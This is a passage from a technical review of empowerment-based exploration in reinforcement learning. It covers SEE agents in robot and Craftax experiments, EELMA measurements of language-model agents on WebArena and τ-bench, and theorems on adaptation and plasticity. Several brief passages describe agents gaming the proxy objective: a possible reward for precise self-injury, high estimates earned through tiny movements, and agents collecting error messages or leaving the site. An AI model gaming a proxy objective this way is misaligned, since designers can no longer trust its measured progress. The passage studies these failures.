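| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | 100 million | Moves a gripper behind the cubes and stays there | Knock the cubes in different directions |

The first two rows use the same ant and arena. Changing the controlled variables was enough to turn an agent that looks for open space into one that looks for a ball. But in AntSoccer, the ant started each episode most of the way to the ball, so it didn't have to search the arena.

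In a recorded episode from each environment, the estimated empowerment rose while the empowerment-seeking policy acted and fell once a skill took over. We would expect this if the policy moves the agent to a state with many options and the skill then commits it to one of them, though each recording comes from a single seed.

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that also train a policy to seek empowerment: VIM, from Mohamed and Rezende, and LatentGCE, the Gaussian-channel method from Zhao, Lu and colleagues. They ran SEE and LatentGCE with five random seeds and VIM with three. In Ant, agents trained with either older method barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither method's agents reliably approached the ball, and LatentGCE agents sometimes kicked it into a corner, where they should have less control over it. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the cubes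 but didn't stay near them.

The researchers wrote their own versions of both methods because neither has complete public code. They tested these versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE found the high-empowerment states in both, but VIM found them in neither. LatentGCE's failure with the larger robots is therefore fairly good evidence that it doesn't scale. VIM's failure is weaker evidence, since this version didn't work on the easy problems either. Both methods also measure open-loop control, over 30 steps for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE, and a walking robot can't do much with a plan fixed that far in advance.

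### Tools, houses and survival

The game was Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter that Keller and colleagues also used. It has 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and defeating a zombie. The agent receives 1,345 numbers that describe its inventory, its health and the blocks and creatures around it. The controlled variables were the 12 inventory numbers only. The researchers left out health and hunger because an agent could gain empowerment over its health by learning to injure itself by precise amounts.

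Agents trained with SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, counting both the seeking phase and the skill that followed. This result comes from five seeds, each tested in 128 new worlds. The best earlier agent without a task reward unlocked about 5.5. It used C-TeC, a method from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) that had done better than RND, ICM and another novelty bonus.

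C-TeC rewards an agent for almost the opposite of control. In the ideal case, its reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a)=-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_+\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s_+)\big),$$

which is highest when the state and action reveal as little as possible about what will happen later. An agent earns more where its future is open, whether or not it can choose among the possibilities. SEE's higher score suggests that being able to choose matters, but two features of the comparison favour SEE.

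It is unclear how much experience SEE used. Ji and colleagues give a budget of a billion steps for both methods, but their list of settings for SEE gives two billion. For each of those steps, SEE also used 0.9 extra steps to train its classifier, by copying states of the game and trying new skills from the copies. If the two billion figure is right, the total is 3.8 billion. SEE also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which a physical robot can't do.

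An agent that learns to control its inventory will also unlock many of the achievements that count towards the score along the way. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for obtaining a material or a tool, and another four are for placing something the agent has gathered or made.

Seven or eight achievements cover only the early part of the game. According to *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023), a standard algorithm that learns from Crafter's own reward can unlock all but four: collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie, and making an iron pickaxe and an iron sword.

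In one episode from a single seed, the seeking policy spent its 100 steps collecting wood, building a crafting table and making a wooden sword. From that point, different skills went on to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, defeat an enemy, or sleep and wake up.

The most striking example is a "house" of plants and crafting tables, which an agent built early in training as a defence against enemies. This example comes from one seed, but Ji and colleagues show agents building things in the other four seeds too. They selected these episodes, and they don't report how often agents build or whether the structures keep enemies out. "House" is also a human description, and the agent's reward contained nothing about shelter.

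Agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, though these examples again come from one seed. To test whether survival alone would explain the other behaviours, the researchers trained an agent that received 1 point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. Agents in the small 2014 world of blocks and lava had already survived and built things by maximising empowerment, but their program could calculate empowerment from known rules, while SEE's agents had to learn what they could control.

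### High estimates from tiny movements

Empowerment is conditional on the starting state, and one version of SEE follows this definition closely by training its classifier only on skills that begin from copied starting states. In Ant, this version overfitted, and the ant hardly moved even though the estimate of empowerment was high. A classifier given the exact starting state can identify a skill from a tiny change in one of 42 measurements, so the skill policy can earn a high reward with very small movements, and the seeking policy gains little by going elsewhere.

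For the robots, SEE therefore trains the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in an episode's skill phase. These pairs are more varied, so the classifier can't rely on small details of a few starting states. This version uses the joint mutual information between the code and both states. SEE also adds random noise to the classifier's input states, so the classifier can't detect changes much smaller than the noise.

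In Craftax-Classic, the conditional version did best. With the joint version, agents still unlocked many achievements, but the estimate of empowerment collapsed. The conditional version may have been safe there because an inventory changes by whole items, so agents can't make tiny changes to it that only a classifier would detect.

A similar problem arose when the researchers made the classifier more flexible by replacing the difference $\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)$ with a general network that receives both states. The estimate in Ant went up, but the behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under standard SEE. A rising estimate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is gaining useful control. Ji and colleagues knew this and also tracked distances and achievements, which were never used as rewards.

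SEE also depends on running the two policies one after the other. Suppose an agent on the 5 by 5 board has a two-step horizon. Empowerment is 3.70 bits in the centre and 2.58 in a corner, but if the agent has practised six distinguishable skills in the corner and only four in the centre, it will estimate 2.58 bits for the corner and 2 for the centre, and so prefer the corner. Starting skills wherever the seeking policy ends up gives the agent practice in the places it is considering. When the researchers trained the policies in separate episodes, the seeking policy ended far from the centre of the arena and from the cubes, and it unlocked few achievements in the game.

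In Craftax-Classic, agents trained with $\lambda=0$ throughout unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version, although their reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. Agents trained with $\lambda=1$ throughout, whose reward was closest to the theory, unlocked far fewer than standard SEE agents. Changing $\lambda$ made little difference for the robots. Each of these variants had only three seeds, but the gap in Craftax-Classic suggests that exploration accounts for much of what the agents achieved there.

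### Two results from the same game

Keller and colleagues found that many competence methods were no better than random exploration in Craftax-Classic, and CSF, on which SEE is based, was among the methods they tested. This doesn't contradict SEE's success, because the two experiments have little in common apart from the game:

| | SEE | Keller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,345 numbers that name blocks, creatures and items | Images of 64 by 64 pixels |
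| Steps without a task reward | 1 to 2 billion, plus copied states | 5 million |
| Control measured over | 12 inventory numbers | The world model's compressed memory |
| Length of a skill when the policy learns | Up to 900 steps in the game | 15 imagined steps |
| Score | Achievements unlocked by the agent itself | Reward earned by a separate task policy trained in the world model |

Images make the problem harder for most methods. On the 2021 benchmark, Laskin and colleagues found that most algorithms lost 20–50% of their performance when given images instead of exact measurements. SEE avoids much of this difficulty in Craftax-Classic because its classifier receives only 12 numbers, which someone has already identified as important.

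The amount of experience differs just as much. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, gave each agent a million steps. SEE's agent starts by acting at random and reduces the share of random actions over its first 100 million steps. If that decline is steady, about 95% of its actions are still random after 5 million steps, by which point the exploration phase in the other experiment had ended.

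The scores also reward different behaviour. An agent that makes the same tools in every episode can unlock many achievements but still collect poor data for a world model.

Nobody has yet compared SEE with plain prediction error or *Never Give Up* using the same input and number of steps, either. In experiments by Keller and colleagues, those two methods improved performance on new tasks by an average of 17.7% and 23.8% of a fully trained agent's score, while a version of C-TeC improved it by only 0.8%. The evidence so far suggests that empowerment can work in a large game with well-chosen variables and a huge amount of experience, but nobody has shown it working there from images.

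### No task afterwards

Ji and colleagues report no experiment, in the main paper or its appendix, in which an agent trained with SEE then learns a task. The achievement count records what the agent happens to do, so it doesn't measure how quickly the agent can learn a task chosen by a designer.

Fine-tuning would also require a choice that Schneider and his colleagues didn't face, since SEE produces two policies. The seeking policy would bring the agent to a good starting state, where a designer could either train that policy further or let a controller choose among the skills. In the game, the seeking policy has practised only the first 100 steps of an episode, so it may be a poor policy to fine-tune for a task that takes 1,000.

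The game's own reward may also leave little room for improvement when experience is plentiful. *Craftax* (2024) tested exploration bonuses alongside the task reward in the full game, which is larger than Craftax-Classic. Over a billion steps, none improved performance and one made it significantly worse, which the paper suggests is because the task reward was already frequent enough to learn from. Bonuses differ from pre-training, but the result suggests testing SEE's agents on tasks with rare rewards or with few training steps with the task reward.

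### Measuring control in language-model agents

Language-model agents act in even larger environments because they read and write text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method for estimating how much such an agent's actions influence what happens next. EELMA measures existing agents rather than training them, and none of the agents in the study was trying to gain empowerment.

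The quantity is a form of effective empowerment. For each state $s_t$ that an agent visits, it is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a state $S_*$ some random number of steps later, averaged over all visited states:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(A_t;S_*\mid s_t)\big].$$

EELMA estimates this from records of the text that the agent read, $o_t$, and the actions it took, $a_t$. A language model first turns each text into a short list of numbers. Two contrastive scores then measure how well a later text $o_*$ fits what came before, once with the action and once without it. The estimate is the average difference:

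$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o_t,a_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*)-\phi(o_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*)\big].$$

If knowing the action doesn't help predict the later text, the two scores are about equal and the estimate is close to zero. Training errors can make the estimate slightly negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a 5 by 5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are small enough to calculate each state's true empowerment. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values across states was between 0.80 and 0.94.

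Text adds the problem that many sentences can describe the same state. A method that counts exact strings treats each wording as a new state. When the researchers varied the wording in the grid, this method's typical error was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are less clear. EELMA's error was also smaller there in the main comparison, at 0.127 bits against 0.438, but the appendix reports an average estimate of only 0.025 bits from varied wording, when the true average was 0.295.

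In both games, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, averaged over many goals. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell.

The next experiment used WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which are now well behind the best models. In three of the four types of website, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on getting around the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was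 only 0.39, though simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was did worse, reaching at most 0.16.

The choice of reward affects which agent ranks higher. Song and colleagues used a discounted reward, which favours agents that finish quickly. On the imitation of Reddit, o3 completed 17.1% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14.2%, but GPT-4o took fewer steps when it succeeded and so had the higher discounted reward. Its estimated empowerment was also much higher, at 0.71 bits compared with 0.39 for o3.

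EELMA also gave high scores to some useless behaviour. Qwen left the imitation Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. On τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents call software tools, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and more reward on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment estimates. They invented many different invalid commands, and each produced a different error message.

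The estimates for single actions were more informative in a test where agents had to find a password and log in as a site's administrator. The average estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones, although the agents received no reward for logging in.

Using these estimates as a training objective remains a suggestion for future work. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train language-model agents to increase the human user's empowerment, not their own. EELMA's correlations are not enough to predict the effect of training an agent on its own empowerment. A more capable model can have both more control and more success without either causing the other. An agent rewarded for a high estimate could also learn to collect error messages.

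## Does more empowerment guarantee better adaptation to unknown tasks?

No. In a world with a finite number of states, empowerment sets a minimum for how well an agent can adapt on average, if future tasks don't favour any state over another. But an agent in a more empowered state can adapt worse than one in a less empowered state. In continuous worlds, or when tasks favour some states, an agent can have any amount of empowerment and gain almost nothing from it.

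Most of these results come from *The Geometry of Empowerment*, in which Ji and colleagues tried to prove the hypothesis of Salge and his co-authors that empowerment helps with a range of goals. The paper extends the analysis of skill discovery in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021).

### Policies as points

Both papers describe a policy by its state occupancy. Suppose an agent picks one of three rooms and stays there. A policy that always picks room A has the occupancy (1, 0, 0), and one that tosses a coin between A and B has (½, ½, 0). If we plot each policy's occupancy as a point, the possible policies fill a triangle, with the three policies that always pick the same room at its vertices.

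In larger worlds the shape has more dimensions, and the agent can't reach every part of it. But any mixture of two reachable occupancies is also reachable, so the shape has no holes or dents. If $\rho(s)$ is a policy's occupancy, its expected total reward is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s).$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, multiplied by a constant, so a mixture of policies cannot do better than the best policy in the mixture. So every reward has an optimal policy at a vertex, and every vertex is optimal for some reward.

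### The best start against the worst task

Skill discovery by mutual information learns skills at vertices of the set of achievable state distributions, as far as possible from their average. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that pushing the skills apart also moves their average to the middle of that set. The average is therefore a good starting point for an unknown task, because it is close to all the other policies.

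They imagined an opponent who sees the agent's initial occupancy $\rho$ and then picks the reward. The agent responds by moving to a new occupancy $\rho^*$, and its cost is the reward it still misses plus the distance it has moved:

$$\text{cost}(\rho,r)=\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the occupancy of the best policy for the reward. The theorem is

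$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\ \text{cost}(\rho,r)=\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z),$$

and the best initial $\rho$ is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

The agent can always move to the best policy, so its loss is never more than the distance from $\rho$ to the farthest policy. The opponent can force that loss by choosing the reward $r(s)=\log\big(\rho^+(s)/\rho(s)\big)$, where $\rho^+$ is now the farthest policy. The best starting point is therefore the one that minimises the distance to its farthest policy. By a standard result in information theory, this minimum distance equals the channel capacity.

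In the three-room world, an agent that starts by picking rooms with equal probability is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits from each vertex. If it picks room A half the time and rooms B and C a quarter of the time each, it is 1 bit from A but 2 bits from B and C, so the opponent would put the reward in B or C.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The opponent picks the worst reward, so the theorem doesn't describe average performance.
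- The agent changes its occupancy directly and exactly. Real agents have to collect data and adjust the weights of a network, which may have quite different effects. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized."
- Each skill has its own parameters. Skills that share one network may be unable to produce some occupancies.
- Every attempt begins from the same distribution of starting states.

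The optimal starting policy picks a skill at random and follows it. Schneider and colleagues use this geometry to argue that their pre-trained agent begins near the centre and so adapts quickly. But the geometry doesn't support their empowerment-seeking policy. If an agent always starts in one corner of the 5 by 5 board, walks to the centre of the board and waits, it never visits the opposite corner. Its $\rho$ is zero there, so its distance to any policy that goes there is infinite, the worst possible value. A little randomness makes the distance finite, but the theorem still gives no reason to prefer the policy that waits.

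### Why the skills can't cover every task

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the simpler method of trying each learned skill on the new task and keeping the best will fail for many rewards, however many skill codes the designers provide.

All the skills the agent uses must be equally far from their average, so each new skill adds an equation that the average has to satisfy. In a world with $|\mathcal S|$ states, these equations have only $|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, which are the distance and the $|\mathcal S|-1$ free numbers in the average occupancy. The agent can therefore learn at most $|\mathcal S|$ different skills, unless extra vertices happen to lie at exactly the same distance.

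The number of vertices can be as high as $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With 25 states and five actions, there can be about $3\times10^{17}$ vertices, but the agent learns at most 25 distinct skills. If it had 1,000 skill codes, at least 975 would produce duplicates. The agent may also learn fewer skills than there are states. In one of the paper's three-state examples, it learns two.

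Changing the objective doesn't obviously help. Counting actions as well as states raises the limit to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ skills, but both versions covered three of the six vertices in the researchers' test case. The researchers knew of no practical algorithm that finds all the vertices.

### Empowerment as a radius

Eysenbach and colleagues kept the starting point fixed. Ji and colleagues instead compared starting points, which is what an agent has to do when it seeks potential empowerment. Let $\mathcal P(s_0)$ be the set of all occupancies that the agent can reach from state $s_0$. They proved that

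$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s_0)}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The right-hand side is the radius of the smallest "ball" that contains every reachable future, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The centre, $q$, is the average occupancy of the best skills, and those skills lie on the ball's surface. The radius is 1.58 bits from a hallway that leads to three rooms, 1 bit from a spot where only two of them are still reachable, and zero from a dead end.

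Ji and colleagues call the states with the largest radius "central." A central state is one from which the possible futures differ the most, and it need not be in the middle of a map. It is also different from the centre of the ball, which is a distribution over those futures.

They also express empowerment in terms of numbers of attempts. Suppose an agent has eight skills, each of which reliably leads to a different room. It needs eight attempts on average to reach a given room if it picks a skill at random every time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. The difference in logarithms is $\log_2 8-\log_2 1=3$ bits, which is its empowerment. In general, potential empowerment is the largest average reduction in the logarithm of the number of attempts that any set of skills can achieve.

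Two small grids show how this kind of centrality differs from being in the physical middle. In one, a 5 by 5 grid with walls, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and can pick up a key at the top. It needs the key to enter the areas on either side. The agent trained on potential empowerment walked past the middle square to fetch the key, then came back to the middle and stayed. With the key, it had many more possible futures from that square than it had without it.

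The other is an 8 by 8 grid divided by walls with a narrow opening. With $\gamma=0.5$, which gives an average horizon of about two steps, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each room. With $\gamma=0.95$, or about 20 steps, it was concentrated around the doorway, regardless of the doorway's position. An agent in the doorway can soon be deep in either room, depending on the skill it chooses. Narrowness was bad for empowerment in the earlier corridor example, but over a long enough horizon, a narrow place that connects two large areas can have the highest empowerment.

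### A minimum for adaptation

To connect empowerment with tasks, Ji and colleagues had to specify which tasks might come up. They assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over states. If $b$ is uniform, the variance equals the number of states. With this scaling, splitting every state into two identical halves doesn't change the distribution of total rewards, so the results don't depend on how finely the world is divided into states.

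The agent adapts by looking at the reward and picking its best skill. Its average reward after doing so is

$$J(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{s_+\mid s_0,z}\big[r(s_+)\big]\Big].$$

An agent with only one skill would get zero on average. For an agent with several, the theorem is

$$J(s_0)\ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.80.$$

The right-hand side is about half the mutual information only if the information is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats, so each bit of control guarantees about 0.34 units of reward.

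The proof has two steps. First, a skill whose outcomes differ a lot from the average will do very well under some rewards and very badly under others. The agent can ignore the skill when it would do badly, so on average the agent benefits from the difference. Second, mutual information can only be large if some skills have outcomes that differ a lot from the average.

On the 5 by 5 board, suppose the reward depends only on where the agent is after two steps. There are 25 cells, so each cell's reward has a standard deviation of 5, and the same proof gives these numbers:

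| Start | Reachable cells | Empowerment | Guaranteed reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | 3.70 bits | 1.27 | 8.34 |
| Middle of an edge | 9 | 3.17 bits | 1.09 | 7.43 |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.89 | 6.34 |

The guarantee is correct but weak, because the guaranteed amount is only about a seventh of what the agent actually gets. Ji and colleagues found that the guarantee becomes tighter as the effects of actions become more reliable, and looser as the number of possible outcomes grows.

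The more empowered cell is also the better one here. When the agent can reach each cell with certainty and every cell's reward comes from the same distribution, having more cells to choose from raises the values in both columns. The intuition that empowerment is good preparation comes mostly from worlds like this one.

Even here, the theorem covers only part of what pre-training is for. It assumes that the agent has already reached $s_0$, has learned skills that work from there, and knows which skill the new reward favours. These assumptions fit SEE, which trains both a seeking policy and skills, better than the method of Schneider and colleagues, which keeps a single policy and adjusts it by trial and error. The theorem doesn't bound how many steps that adjustment takes.

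### Two sharp outcomes or three blurred ones

A higher minimum doesn't imply a higher value, as an example from Ji and colleagues shows. From one state, the agent has two skills that always reach their targets. From another, it has three skills that each reach their target with probability 23/30, or about 77%, and otherwise land on one of the other two targets. The first state has more empowerment, but the agent adapts better from the second.

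Their numbers partly depend on how they scaled the rewards. They set the variance to the number of targets, so rewards vary more in the three-target example. If both states belonged to one world, with the same spread of rewards everywhere, the two certain outcomes would still be slightly better. The order does reverse if the three skills are a little more accurate, with the break-even point at about 78%. The last two columns below give the average reward after the agent picks its best skill:

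| Skills | Empowerment | Reward with a standard deviation of 1 | Reward with the paper's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, always accurate | 1.00 bit | 0.564 | 0.80 |
| Three, 77% accurate | 0.57 bits | 0.550 | 0.95 |
| Three, 80% accurate | 0.66 bits | 0.592 | 1.03 |
| Three, always accurate | 1.58 bits | 0.846 | 1.47 |

The order can reverse because errors reduce information by a larger fraction than they reduce reward, so empowerment undervalues having many options that the agent can't reach reliably. Lowering accuracy from 100% to 80% removes 58% of the information that the three skills convey, since an observer can no longer be sure which skill the agent used. But it removes only 30% of the expected reward, because an agent that usually reaches the best of three targets still does well.

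*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, proves that if an agent picks the option with the highest score on one scale, its loss on another scale is at most the amount by which the gap between the two scores varies across all the options. A constant gap causes no loss, however large it is, because it leaves the order of the options unchanged. Designers therefore can't justify pre-training for empowerment just by showing that empowerment predicts adaptation well in the state the agent ends up in. They would also have to check the states it passed over, where the gap may be different.

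### Many bits in a small space

The problem is worse in continuous worlds. Suppose an agent has 1,024 skills, and each takes it to a different spot within a millimetre of the same point. With perfect sensors, the agent's final position reveals which skill it used, so with $\gamma=0.99$ its empowerment is $0.99\times\log_2 1024=9.9$ bits.

Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre. Any two of the spots are at most 2 millimetres apart, so the best skill beats the worst by at most about 0.002 points. Two skills that end 10 metres apart would give only 0.99 bits of empowerment, but choosing the better one could gain up to 9.9 points.

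Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when skills barely differ in reward. For any number of skills $K$ and any radius $\varepsilon$, they construct a world with $\gamma\log K$ of empowerment in which no smooth reward of this kind separates two skills by more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With infinitely many skills, empowerment is infinite and the same bound holds. This doesn't contradict their earlier theorem, which gave every state an independent reward, so even very close states could have completely different rewards.

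They don't show that every continuous world is like this, and some tasks depend on tiny differences. A robot putting a peg in a tight hole, for example, may need to control its position to a fraction of a millimetre. But for most movement tasks, a smooth reward is the more natural assumption.

The practical symptoms appeared in the noiseless simulations of Jung and his colleagues and in the version of SEE whose ant hardly moved. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) similarly reports that skill discovery objectives based on mutual information tend to favour static skills that change the state very little.

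Adding noise helps because it makes very similar outcomes indistinguishable. If the agent's sensors were accurate only to a centimetre, its 1,024 skills would give it almost no empowerment. But someone has to decide how much noise to add, and that decision determines which differences between outcomes count.

Another remedy is the Wasserstein distance, which Park and colleagues use in METRA. It should suit smooth rewards, because the Wasserstein distance between two skills' outcomes is exactly the largest difference in average reward that any reward with a slope of at most 1 can produce between them. This distance is at most 2 millimetres between any two of the 1,024 skills. METRA measures distance in time steps, so a "smooth" reward would be one that differs little between states a few steps apart. Using the Wasserstein distance removes the particular failure described here, but this argument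 isn't yet a theorem about adaptation. Ji and colleagues leave the search for a measure that fits both information and reward to future work.

### Rewards in the wrong places

The adaptation theorem also assumes that tasks don't favour any state over another. Suppose instead that rewards, positive or negative, appear only in the four corners of the 5 by 5 board, and that the agent again has two steps. From the centre it can reach 13 cells, but none is a corner, so its reward is always zero. From a corner it can reach only six cells, but it can stay if that corner's reward is positive and leave if it is negative. If corner rewards have a standard deviation of 1, it gets 0.40 on average. The centre has more empowerment than a corner, 3.70 bits compared with 2.58, but the agent's choices affect its reward only if it starts in a corner.

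Ji and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for such cases. The guaranteed minimum is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the (rescaled) rewards vary in each direction and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where they vary least. The guaranteed minimum is therefore zero if the rewards never vary in some direction.

The actual benefit could still be larger than a guaranteed benefit of zero, so they also construct worlds where the agent's empowerment is as large as one likes and its actual benefit is zero. In these worlds, rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills don't affect. The television with a remote control for 1,000 still pictures is an example, if no task depends on which picture is showing.

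Without information about tasks, an agent can distinguish states only by how much control they offer. What is easy to control may not be what people later care about.

Csaky proves a similar result for agents that have to discover a hidden fact about the world. An agent that maximises plain empowerment may spend its effort on a distraction that it can set freely, and learn nothing about the fact. He proposes counting control over something only if changing it would help the agent gather relevant evidence or would affect its future task reward. An agent following this rule would ignore the television. But applying the rule requires knowing the relevant fact or task, which designers don't know during pre-training.

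### An agent that must still learn

Adapting to a new task also requires the agent to respond to what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its later actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed plan has zero plasticity.

The definition of plasticity mirrors that of empowerment, which measures the flow in the other direction. The agent's actions are the environment's observations, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it. The researchers illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. The influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity.

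They then prove that the two flows compete. If $A_{1:i}$ stands for the agent's first $i$ actions and $O_{1:i}$ for its first $i$ observations, then over $n$ steps

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1})}_{\text{empowerment}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1})}_{\text{plasticity}}=I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}).$$

The right-hand side can't exceed either $n\log_2|\mathcal A|$ or $n\log_2|\mathcal O|$, where $|\mathcal O|$ is the number of possible observations. If an agent's empowerment equals the right-hand side, its plasticity is zero, and vice versa.

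This limit doesn't necessarily count against training an agent to seek control before it has to learn a task. The empowerment in the equation is what a particular agent achieves, a form of effective empowerment, so an agent can be in a state with high potential empowerment without that counting towards the limit. The limit also applies only within one period, and Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between phases of high empowerment and high plasticity. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning could be an example of this.

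The allowance is also larger than needed in the experiments so far. In the grid used by Schneider and his co-authors, with five actions and 32 steps per attempt, it is about 74 bits per attempt. Finding which of 167 cells contains the goal takes only 7.4 bits.

A more serious concern is that an agent that seeks control may not learn about what it can't control. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random. The lever's influence gradually increases along the corridor until, at the other end, it controls the light completely. A mouse that goes where it has the most control gets no information about the random process that governs the other lights, so it will never find out if that process slowly changes.

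Seeking plasticity instead would be no better. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derived a method for maximising plasticity and tested it in small worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. It always took the same action in the same state, so its actions added no information beyond the state. In a larger grid, the agent could cross a bridge to either a room where it moved freely or one where every action sent it to a random cell. It chose the random room, where it had plenty to react to but no control. An agent seeking empowerment would avoid that room, because its empowerment there is zero.

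Plasticity in this sense is therefore not the same as the ability to learn. A thermostat, for example, responds to every change in temperature but never learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) points out that an agent that merely reacts can have high plasticity, and suggests also measuring how much the agent's parameters change.

The measure can also fail to detect learning. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions determine everything it will observe. On a deterministic board with a fixed start and goal, even an agent that quickly learned the way to the goal would score zero. They suggest instead measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or choice of policy, which would be closer to what fine-tuning requires.

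## What must designers still specify?

Designers must still choose the actions, outcomes and horizon in the formula for empowerment, even though the formula contains no goal. They must also decide what the agent senses and where it trains. Each of these choices can change which state has the highest empowerment, and therefore what the agent learns to do.

Salge and colleagues made this point about sensors and actions in their survey, and saw it as an opportunity. Designers can change an agent's behaviour, without changing the agent or its world, by calculating empowerment from only some of the sensor readings. Empowerment therefore still needs human input, because designers have to specify what counts as an outcome even though they don't have to specify what the agent should achieve.

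### The controlled variables

The clearest example is the simulated ant that Ji and colleagues trained with SEE. The ant went to the middle of the arena when the classifier that judged whether skills had different effects received all 42 measurements, and to the ball when the classifier received only the ball's position. The policy received all 42 measurements in both cases.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers changed the ball's starting position as well as the ant's. The ball started 1.5 metres beyond the centre in the first setting and at the centre in the second, so both ants ended up near the middle. The clearest difference is that one ant learned skills that took it to different parts of the arena, while the other learned to kick the ball.

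The agent that built a bridge over lava in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also had a restricted measure. It used all its sensors to work out its current state but calculated empowerment only over its final location. It moved blocks because this gave it more places to go, and control over the blocks themselves did not count towards its empowerment.

In the survival game, Ji and colleagues measured control over the inventory alone, so that the agent would not learn to injure itself. Suppose health runs from 1 to 9. An agent that can only keep its health at 9 has no control over it, since there is just one outcome. An agent that can also injure itself by exact amounts has nine possible outcomes, or 3.17 bits of control. Because empowerment depends on how many values the agent can bring about, and not on whether those values are good, measuring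 control over health would reward the second agent, although most designers would prefer the first.

Leaving a variable out only partly avoids this problem. If health is left out, the agent is indifferent to it, except where poor health would reduce its control over something else. A dead agent can't collect wood, so the agent still has a reason to stay alive, but no reason to avoid an injury that doesn't affect its inventory.

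### Actions, horizon, sensors and surroundings

The action set can matter as much as the variables. If the agent on the 5 by 5 board can only move up, move down or stay put, its two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits in the middle row and 1.58 bits in the top or bottom row. It will go to the middle row of the column it started in. Designers can also build knowledge of a task into the actions, as Jung and his colleagues did when they gave their acrobot a ready-made balancing controller.

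*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that short-term and long-term empowerment will generally lead to different actions, and that an agent trying to survive in an open-ended world should consider several time scales at once. Suppose an agent with the usual five actions stands in a narrow corridor. A hall of 100 cells lies four steps ahead. To one side is a pit, a 3 by 3 room. The agent can drop into the middle of it but can never leave.

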